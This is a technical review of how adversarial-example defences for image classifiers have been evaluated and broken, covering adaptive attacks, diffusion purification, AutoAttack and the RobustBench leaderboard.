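Another detector measured how typical an image's activations were in the classifier's last hidden layer. Evading it on MNIST nearly doubled the mean distance between the original and adversarial images, to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. The detector was useless on CIFAR-10 because the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

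The hardest detector to evade used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The detector classifies the same image many times with different parts switched off and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first built this variation into $G$ as before, and the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. A developer who stopped there could honestly have reported that the detector had withstood an adaptive attack.

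They looked for the reason instead. The detector calculates the variation from probabilities, not logits, so the loss had the scaling problem that $G$ was supposed to avoid. They dropped $G$, drew $K$ fixed copies of the network with different parts switched off, and added up the ordinary logit-margin loss for each copy:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

If all the copies give the target label, a new random copy will probably give it too, so the detector will measure little variation. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It changed images by a mean distance of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance was roughly five times the usual one, though people still couldn't see the change. The attackers considered this the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken.

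### Why it is hard to attack your own defence

Carlini and Wagner kept attacking the detector after their first attempt failed because they wanted to break it, whereas its developers would have had every reason to stop. Carlini and colleagues base much of their 2019 guidance on this problem. A claim of robustness means that *no* attack within the threat model works, and nobody can try every attack. The evidence consists of failed attacks, so its strength depends on how much effort went into them. Someone who has spent months on a defence and has just watched the standard attacks fail is inclined to believe that it works. The guidance asks them to try as hard as they can at that point to prove it ineffective.

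Bugs in an attack are also hard to notice because they make the defence look better. Developers therefore have less reason to look for them than for most bugs, which make a product look worse.

A defence that withstands the best published attack can still be vulnerable, because researchers developed that attack and chose its default settings while working on earlier defences. A new defence changes something about the network, and the attack may no longer suit it. Carlini and colleagues therefore want developers to ask what in the defence might stop an existing attack from working, and then to change the attack accordingly. Similarly, if a developer tests an adversarially trained network with the same attack used in training, a good score may mean only that the network has learned to resist that attack.

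The guidance also rejects tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their study of detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even against it. They now regret not making this explicit, and ask others not to cite the study to justify such tests.

The guidance contains a long checklist, with a warning against relying on it. A useless defence could pass every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences known at the time, doesn't satisfy all of them. Each item was included because it would have exposed a flaw in some past evaluation, so the list is no guide to flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, one item is to double the number of attack steps and check that the success rate doesn't rise. This check will reveal an attack that stopped too early, but not one that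 uses the wrong loss function.

Developers are poorly placed to find their own mistakes, so the guidance stresses releasing the code and trained network for others to check. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the nine defences from ICLR 2018 than testing them.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of them already tested this way, and used existing techniques to reduce the accuracy of every one well below the original claim.

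Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they attacked, but they had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. They did settle on the list before attacking, though, and they reported every result. They also wrote to all the developers before publication. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. The researchers don't dismiss the ideas behind the defences, since some version of them might still improve robustness.

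Two of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All and The Odds Are Odd, failed for quite different reasons.

### k-Winners-Take-All

In each layer of the network, this defence keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and the defence keeps one of them. The next layer receives (3.0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.1, the next layer receives (0, 3.1, 0) instead. The developers wanted this effect, which makes the network's output jump so often that the gradient at one point is no guide to what happens slightly further away.

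The defence deliberately masks gradients, and its developers knew that a gradient attack might fail for that reason alone. They therefore also tested it with adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which they believed was the strongest black-box attack. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

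Tramèr and colleagues began by running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated erratically, and the attack seemed to find errors by luck. They then plotted the correct class's lead over the other classes as they moved away from a clean image in a random direction. The lead stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1% of the input.

The plot suggested an attack. On a staircase, the ground under your feet is level, but you can tell which way is up by comparing the height a few steps to either side. In the same way, an attacker can estimate the overall slope by comparing the loss at many random points around the image. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random changes for each estimate, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and took 100 steps, which comes to two million evaluations per image. (Their printed formula averages gradients, which would miss the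 jumps. The surrounding text describes differences in the loss, and is probably what they meant.)

Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the model with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. The defence had therefore cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, as thermometer encoding had partly done two years earlier.

The developers' main mistake was trusting the transfer attack. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they are trained from different random weights. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. An attack that queried the defended network directly would have been slower but much more informative.

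### The Odds Are Odd

This defence is a detector. It relies on the idea that adding random noise to an adversarial example changes the logits more than adding it to an ordinary image. Let $m_i(x) = Z(x)_y - Z(x)_i$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over another class $i$. The detector measures how much of the lead is lost, on average, under noise $\eta$:

$$\text{drop}_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[m_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

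It rejects the image if the drop exceeds a threshold for any class. The developers claimed that it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

The table uses invented numbers to show how different attacks look to the detector.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD example | 40 | 15 | 25 |
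| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Example made to imitate an ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The detector catches PGD examples because PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead. It also catches examples from minimum-norm attacks, because these attacks stop at the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to switch the label back.

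The developers tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with Expectation over Transformation, which averages over random noise so that the wrong label survives it. This attack succeeded more often than PGD alone, but still rarely. Its examples resisted noise better, but its loss did not keep the wrong label's lead over the other labels to a normal size.

Tramèr and colleagues asked what an example would need in order to pass, and concluded that it should have the same logits as an ordinary image. For each image $x$, they picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

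$$\lVert Z(x') - Z(x_t) \rVert_2^2 .$$

The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise and took more compute caught only 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many ordinary images. When the attack also averaged its new loss over the noise, the detector caught none of the examples.

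Averaging over the noise was therefore the right technique, but it was used with the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack would probably not work if the classifier had been adversarially trained, because matching another class's logits is hard on such a network. The defence combined with adversarial training would need a separate test.

### The recurring errors

k-Winners-Take-All tested its defence with a suitable loss, but the search couldn't optimize it effectively. The search worked in The Odds Are Odd's evaluation, but a higher loss didn't mean a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always correspond to stronger attacks, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the original evaluations. More computing power doesn't fix this problem. Running PGD with unlimited computing power against The Odds Are Odd would only have made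 the examples easier to detect.

Many developers also reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others attacked only part of the system, for example by leaving out a step that preprocesses the image. Several trained the network on adversarial examples from a weak attack and then claimed robustness that disappeared under a stronger one.

Complexity can also make an evaluation misleading. One defence calculates each logit by combining four scores from three networks, with random sampling at each stage. The original evaluation attacked all of these components at once, and the defence kept some accuracy even when the allowed changes were large enough that it should have had none. Tramèr and colleagues brought its accuracy on MNIST below 50% by trying a few thousand random changes per image. This worked partly because the random sampling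 made the classifier misclassify an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it got an error.

Another defence applied $\log(\exp(y))$ to its outputs. Mathematically this equals $y$, but computing it made the gradients unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than the developers had. They started with gradient descent on a single loss and added to it only when they knew why the simple version had failed. When an attack with five terms fails, it is hard to tell which term caused the failure. They conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Their results support the claim about a single strategy better than the claim about automation, since a program could in principle try many strategies.

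### Defences that adapt to each input

A later group of defences does extra work on every image before classifying it. Some alter the image to remove any adversarial change, and others adjust the network itself. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. The budget was 2/255 for the defence that corrects internal activity and 8/255 for the rest. The table compares each defence's robust accuracy with that of the same network without the defence.

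| What the defence does | Claimed | Re-measured | Network without the defence | Slower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 |
| Corrects the network's internal activity | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 |
| Alters the image to raise the loss for all classes together | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 |
| Raises the network's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 |
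| Makes the answers for altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 |
| Alters the image using a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Alters the image until a detector accepts it | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 |
| Restores structure by comparison with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 |

Four of the nine defences made a robust network slightly worse. The re-measured figures can look good, such as the 61.0% in the third row, but they come from adversarially training the underlying network. Comparing a defence with the network it is built on is therefore one of the most useful checks in the study.

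Some of the claims of robustness came from a default setting in AutoAttack, the standard package of attacks. When AutoAttack fails on an image, or the network already gets the image wrong, it returns the original image. The original test of the stable-state defence ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and passed the results to the defended one. Because the underlying network was already robust, most of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered images. When Croce and colleagues repeated this transfer test, the defence appeared to have an accuracy of 60.9%. Its accuracy fell to 52.2% when they instead transferred the images with the highest loss found, whether or not these had fooled the first network.

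The defence that raises confidence should have aroused suspicion without any test. It only makes the network more confident in the answer it was already going to give, so it can't correct a mistake. It can, however, make the loss flatter and so confuse an attack that relies on confidence scores. Under a decision-based attack, which sees only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. The defence's developers had pointed out that adversarial examples made on the underlying network would get around it.

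One defence corrects a network's internal activity, and its developers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because an attacker would have to force the corrections towards zero and the gradient of the correction process was too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues reject both points, because the defence might fail even when the corrections aren't zero, and an approximate gradient may be good enough. No trained network was available, so they rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy in the original type of test, instead of the claimed 50%. They then let the defence compute its corrections, treated these as fixed, and took the gradient through the final classification only. Accuracy fell to 9.5% with PGD and to 5.6% with a stronger version of it.

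Croce and colleagues still think defences of this kind are worth pursuing. The last row of the table gives some support for that, because the noise-removal method raised accuracy from zero to 33.7% without any adversarial training. But that is less than half the accuracy its developers had claimed. They had tested the method with a rough approximation to the gradient when they could have computed the real one.

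### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models made noise removal look like a much stronger defence. These models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds enough noise to an image to drown out an adversarial change, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier.

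To test DiffPure against adaptive attacks, its developers worked out how to compute gradients through the whole purification process. They ran several attacks, including AutoAttack, and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites this figure along with later evidence that it was too high.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether these were the right attacks, since researchers had often tailored them to networks with adversarial training. Exact gradients are also hard to compute, because purification can take dozens of steps and the results of all of them normally have to be kept in memory. *ADBM* (2024) instead recomputes the results when they are needed, then runs ordinary PGD with many steps and many random samples. Under this attack, DiffPure's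 robust accuracy with 100 purification steps was between 41% and 46%, depending on the sampling method. *ADBM* also proposes a rival defence, so its developers had a motive to find a low figure, but anyone can check a successful attack.

The remedy for missing gradients that needs less compute is to assume, when computing the gradient, that the purifier does nothing. This works badly for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on clean images. JPEG compression and blurring barely change an image, so the assumption is nearly true. A diffusion model changes even a clean image substantially, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the purifier does.

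Robust accuracy also depends on the amount of noise added during purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that it was highest when the purification process was of intermediate length. A short process was vulnerable because its gradients are easier to compute, while a long one damaged the image and lowered clean accuracy. Part of the apparent benefit of a longer process may therefore be that it is harder to attack, not that it removes more of the adversarial change.

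*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) provides more direct evidence against the idea that purification removes adversarial changes. It gives the attacker the random numbers that the purifier will use. The purifiers then couldn't remove the changes, and the study concludes that they had relied on randomness to keep the attacker from finding an effective direction. This attacker is stronger than most threat models allow, since a defence may draw fresh random numbers each time, but the result helps explain where the robustness comes from.

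Randomness also complicates the usual remedy of averaging gradients over many random draws. If the gradients point towards raising a pixel on half of the draws and lowering it on the other half, they average to zero, even though either change would fool the classifier half the time. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of conflict and avoids it by concentrating on the draws that are easiest to attack.

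They also object to testing each adversarial example only once. Suppose each altered image gets past the purifier on 30% of attempts. A single test per image would give a robust accuracy of about 70%, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%, chance of succeeding at least once. Athalye and colleagues had used the opposite rule, counting an attack only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. The appropriate rule depends on whether the attacker can retry. Someone uploading a banned picture often can, but someone holding up a mask at a guarded gate probably can't.

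In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) blame the inflated results on inaccurate gradients and single tests, and report that purification collapses once the evaluation corrects them. They also argue that an attack through the purifier mainly targets the diffusion model, making it produce adversarial images instead of natural ones. If so, the diffusion model is one more network that an attacker can fool, much like the second networks that Carlini and Wagner fooled in 2017.

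The lowest accuracy figures for purification come from a different threat model. Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes to an image, which a noise remover tends not to remove. In tests reported by *TARO* (2026), it cut the accuracy of two standard purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so it doesn't refute a claim of robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255. The 41% to 46% from *ADBM* is the fairer comparison for that claim.

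*TARO* proposes a purifier and reports that it remains much more robust under the same attack. The purifier also withstood adversarial examples transferred from the DiffPure version, but k-Winners-Take-All had passed a transfer test too. Until other researchers have attacked the purifier, its result is no better established than DiffPure's 70.64% was in 2022.

### Bugs in the code

Sometimes a defence appears robust only because of a bug. Nicholas Carlini found one in Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference in 2024, and showed that correcting one line of code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Its developers responded by adding a new component, but that also had a bug, and changing one more line made the defence weaker than the baseline.

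Code errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The first re-evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", for example, made changes to the inputs that were larger than allowed. Attack code therefore needs checking as much as defence code.

### Testing the attack

A weak attack and a strong defence can give the same result, so the tester needs to measure the attack separately. A simple way, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for any new attack, is to run it on defences already known to be broken, or on a network the tester has deliberately broken. If the attack fails there, its failure against a new defence is not evidence that the defence works.

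*Indicators of Attack Failure* describes six automatic checks that look for problems while an attack is running, each linked to a particular kind of failure and a suggested fix. In tests on more than 15 models, the checks helped to find and repair faulty evaluations. The work also uncovered two previously undescribed kinds of failure, both affecting many popular attack programs. The checks can detect a stalled attack, but they are less likely to help when the search runs smoothly towards the wrong goal, as it did with *The Odds Are Odd*.

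*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test that plants adversarial examples for the attack to find. The tester takes an image and replaces the defended network's last layer with one that chooses between two labels. The new layer learns to give one label to random points close to the image and the other to a chosen point near the edge of the budget. The tester then runs the attack on the modified network, which certainly has an adversarial example within the budget.

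If the attack succeeds on 60 of 100 networks with planted adversarial examples, it has missed 40 that certainly exist, so its failures on the original network are weak evidence of robustness. The tester also tries random changes, because if these succeed just as often, the planted examples were too easy to find. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed it.

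An attack passing this test is less informative than an attack failing it, because the planted adversarial examples depend on a new last layer with a simple task, and the real network's adversarial examples may be harder to find.

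## What does a standard benchmark of robustness show?

Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence, take skill and time, and two people attacking the same defence can get different results. A benchmark runs one fixed attack on every network so that the results can be compared. Most researchers now use AutoAttack for this, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They had found that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidance on testing could get it wrong, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without retuning for each new defence.

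AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and keeps the worst result for each image. Two are improved versions of PGD, and the other two, FAB and Square Attack, use quite different search methods.

### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that the loss then usually levels off after a few iterations, so adding more iterations makes a test look more thorough without making it much stronger.

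Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, which is wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if either of two things has happened:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

With 100 iterations, the attack has checkpoints after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, where it decides whether to halve its step size. For example, if 12 of the 19 steps between the first two checkpoints raised the loss, the success rate of 63% is too low, so the attack halves the step size and returns to the best point it has found. The long first stretch lets the attack explore widely, and the later checkpoints come closer together as it settles on one area.

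Each update also keeps some momentum from the one before. If $z^{k+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, the attack moves to

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\Big).$$

With Auto-PGD, the tester chooses only the number of iterations. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the other 11 had masked gradients, and an extremely large fixed step worked best on those. The average gain was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best single version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Changing Auto-PGD's loss as well lowered the average to 48.5%.

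### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

As defensive distillation showed, scaling up the logits can reduce the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. Carlini and Wagner's logit margin avoids the softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle cause trouble there too. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the scale out:

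$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i}{Z(x)_{(1)} - Z(x)_{(3)}}$$

Here $Z(x)_{(1)}$ and $Z(x)_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 2 and 1, the loss is $-(5-2)/(5-1) = -0.75$. Multiplying every logit by 100, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the loss. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

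One CIFAR-10 network in their tests shows how much this can matter. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.7%, which would suggest near-immunity, but with a targeted form of the DLR loss it left 41.2%. The cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every input value, and simply dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. (The network's developers had used a better test than this and claimed only 43.2%.)

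AutoAttack uses the targeted form and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted form gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by more than 12 points.

### FAB and Square Attack

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, is a minimum-norm attack, which means it looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen target class as flat near the current point and moves towards it. The image counts as broken if the smallest change it finds is within the budget. An untargeted version has to compute the boundary with every other class at each step, which takes too much memory for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so AutoAttack again uses nine target classes.

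Square Attack is a black-box attack that uses the model's output scores rather than its gradients, so masked gradients don't stop it. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a misclassification, for up to 5,000 queries.

The benefit of combining attacks is clearest on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that makes the network's output jump erratically. The version Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 79.3% and a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with the DLR loss, Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%, and all four together reduced it to 18.5%. Square Attack, which is black-box, did better than every white-box attack, which is a warning sign of masked gradients. Even 18.5% was probably much too high, since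 the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% on an adversarially trained version of the same defence.

### Re-testing about fifty networks

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random parts, taken from recent papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The other network scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. Croce and Hein also obtained nine results on defences with random parts, using a version of the attack that averaged 20 gradients at each step. All nine were lower than claimed, seven by more than 10 points.

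The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.3% | 0.3% |

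In published results, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation scored 14 and 22 points higher than the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues. When all three were tested with the same attack, both scored lower than that method, so anyone who had chosen between them using only the published figures would have picked a less robust defence.

One MNIST network came with certificates, which make it possible to check how close AutoAttack comes to the true worst case. The certificates prove that the network's robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack found 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. That is encouraging, though a network trained to be easy to certify may also be easy to attack properly. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

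### RobustBench

*RobustBench*, a leaderboard launched in 2020 by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, made this kind of re-testing an ongoing service. It runs AutoAttack on submitted networks, ranks them and publishes many of them for download. The budgets are fixed at 8/255 under $L_\infty$ and 0.5 under $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 under $L_\infty$ for ImageNet. Separate tables cover ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur.

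A fixed attack isn't reliable against every design, so the organisers restrict what they accept. A network must have gradients that are generally non-zero, must give the same output every time for the same input, and must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Each rule roughly corresponds to one of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. The organisers exclude defences that break these rules because they often only make gradient attacks harder, but make an exception for defences that come with proofs of robustness.

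People might design defences to suit AutoAttack, so RobustBench has a second column, "best known robust accuracy", and invites anyone to submit a stronger attack. This column uses the lower figure even when the difference is trivial. For example, the leading CIFAR-100 network has 42.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench lists it at 42.66% because another attack, MALT, did slightly better.

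### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Nearly all the leading entries use some form of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had described it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the weights $\theta$ are fixed and the attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training images. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, running several steps of PGD on each image in a batch and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With ten PGD steps, each batch takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

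For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The best attack lowers the correct class's lead by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which was 0.96 in the worked example with 3,072 inputs. Training against this attack therefore favours weights whose absolute values have a small sum, and a weight is worth keeping only if it adds more to the lead than the attack can remove by using it. For a deep network, PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

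Developers can also mix in unaltered images to protect clean accuracy. Durgule gave equal weight to the losses on clean and altered images, but the clean accuracy of the networks in that study still ranged from 92% down to 84%. It is hard to tell from RobustBench how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, because its main CIFAR-10 table includes only one ordinarily trained network, which is much smaller than the leaders. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary networks for comparison and finds that recent robust networks come closer to their accuracy than early ones did, but that the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

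### From 44% to 74%

The table shows the main steps in the best CIFAR-10 score at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, with figures from RobustBench.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances accuracy against robustness | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
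| 2020 | A much larger network, also with extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Training images from better diffusion models | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a still larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

A good part of the rise came from more training data. The 2020 design scored 57.1% without extra photographs and 65.9% with them. In 2023, moving from a smaller network to a larger one added only 3.4 points. Progress has slowed, from about 22 points in the first three years to about 8 in the next four.

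In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network first, with 73.71%. The ranking may be missing newer networks that score higher, since Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded in August 2025 that the project's code had last changed that March.

RobustBench gives 73.71% for the leader in both columns, which means that no outside attack on it has been registered as beating AutoAttack. The matching figures don't show whether anyone has tried. The nearest independent evidence comes from other adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* used a different set of attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 networks, and its results for the strongest ones, which scored 62% to 68%, were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's. The leader wasn't tested, but it belongs to the same family, so a large drop in its score would be surprising.

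The leading network comes from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024). To estimate how much further the same approach could go, they fitted curves in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* relating robust accuracy to network size and the amount and quality of training data. The curves rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that training the leading network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. They cite the 2024 study for the view that more computing power alone is unlikely to bring networks up to human robustness.

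Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their network. They estimate that human accuracy within the same budget is about 90% too, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that it no longer clearly showed the original object. The experiment was small, but it undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change within the budget of 8/255 leaves the correct answer the same on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A perfect score may therefore be neither possible nor desirable, though the leading network is still about 16 points below the estimated human accuracy.

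### Defences that happen to suit AutoAttack

MeanSparse shows that the organisers were right to worry about this. It is added to a network after adversarial training and removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average, on the theory that adversarial changes depend on these variations while ordinary classification doesn't need them. The table shows its results on three networks at 8/255.

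| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the current leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, an earlier leader | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, the current leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to improve all three networks, but the best known attacks reduced their robust accuracy to below its original level. For the two current leaders, RobustBench attributes the lower figure to Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, the remedy for shattered gradients. This is plausible because MeanSparse flattens small variations, which also flattens the gradient. The drops are modest because the underlying networks are robust without MeanSparse. But a gain of one or two points sets a new record at the top of the table, and AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of these networks by more than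 that.

RobustBench's entry rules also exclude the many defences that use randomness or purify the image first. Their developers often test them with a version of AutoAttack for random networks, which averages gradients over several draws, and then compare their results with one another. Habibi and colleagues report 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100 with this version. Both figures would be well above those of the RobustBench leaders, but the team says the two protocols aren't directly comparable. Their network never trains on adversarial examples. It first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, and its internal units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states and synchronise with one another.

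There is good reason not to accept the 76.6% yet. Habibi and colleagues list DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, at 71.3% under the same protocol, but *ADBM*'s stronger attack had already reduced that to between 41% and 46%. So the protocol can overestimate the robustness of a randomised defence by 25 points or more. Habibi and colleagues also ran other checks, including Square Attack and transfer from another type of network, but earlier defences have passed similar checks and still failed. They also found that increasing the dimension of the oscillators from 2 to 4 raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced robust accuracy. This might be a real property of the network, or the attack might work properly on only one of the two versions. Testing both with an attack designed for the oscillators could show which explanation is right.

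### Does the ranking depend on the attacks?

*Adversarial Frontiers* gives the most systematic answer so far. It runs many minimum-norm attacks on each image and uses the smallest change that any of them finds to plot robust accuracy at every budget. Because running every attack takes a lot of computation, it also builds smaller sets of attacks. Each step adds the attack or extra computation that moves the curve furthest toward the full result, relative to the computation added. The paper selects these sets using 17 networks and tests them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each network.

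At RobustBench's budgets, the largest set found robust accuracy equal to or lower than AutoAttack's on all 13 networks under $L_2$. The difference averaged 1.5 points and was largest on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack found 20.3% and the largest set found 15.5%. Under $L_\infty$, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points on average. The largest set makes up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. AutoAttack needs fewer passes on weak networks, because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds. Under $L_\infty$, its average ranged from 192 passes per image to 6,691, depending on the network.

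Changing the attacks hardly affected the ranking of the networks. Under $L_\infty$ the 13 networks ranked the same with both sets of attacks, apart from one tie, and under $L_2$ a single pair swapped places because of a difference of one image in 1,000. For adversarially trained networks, the choice between two good sets of attacks matters little. This conclusion doesn't apply to defences such as MeanSparse, which *Adversarial Frontiers* couldn't have tested properly because all its attacks rely on gradients.

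The choice of budget matters much more. When *Adversarial Frontiers* re-ranked the networks using AutoAttack at a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under $L_2$, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under $L_\infty$. The paper proposes ranking networks by the area under the whole curve. On CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$, the network ranked first by area is only third at 8/255. But a developer who knows what changes an attacker can make would care about one part of the curve, not the average.

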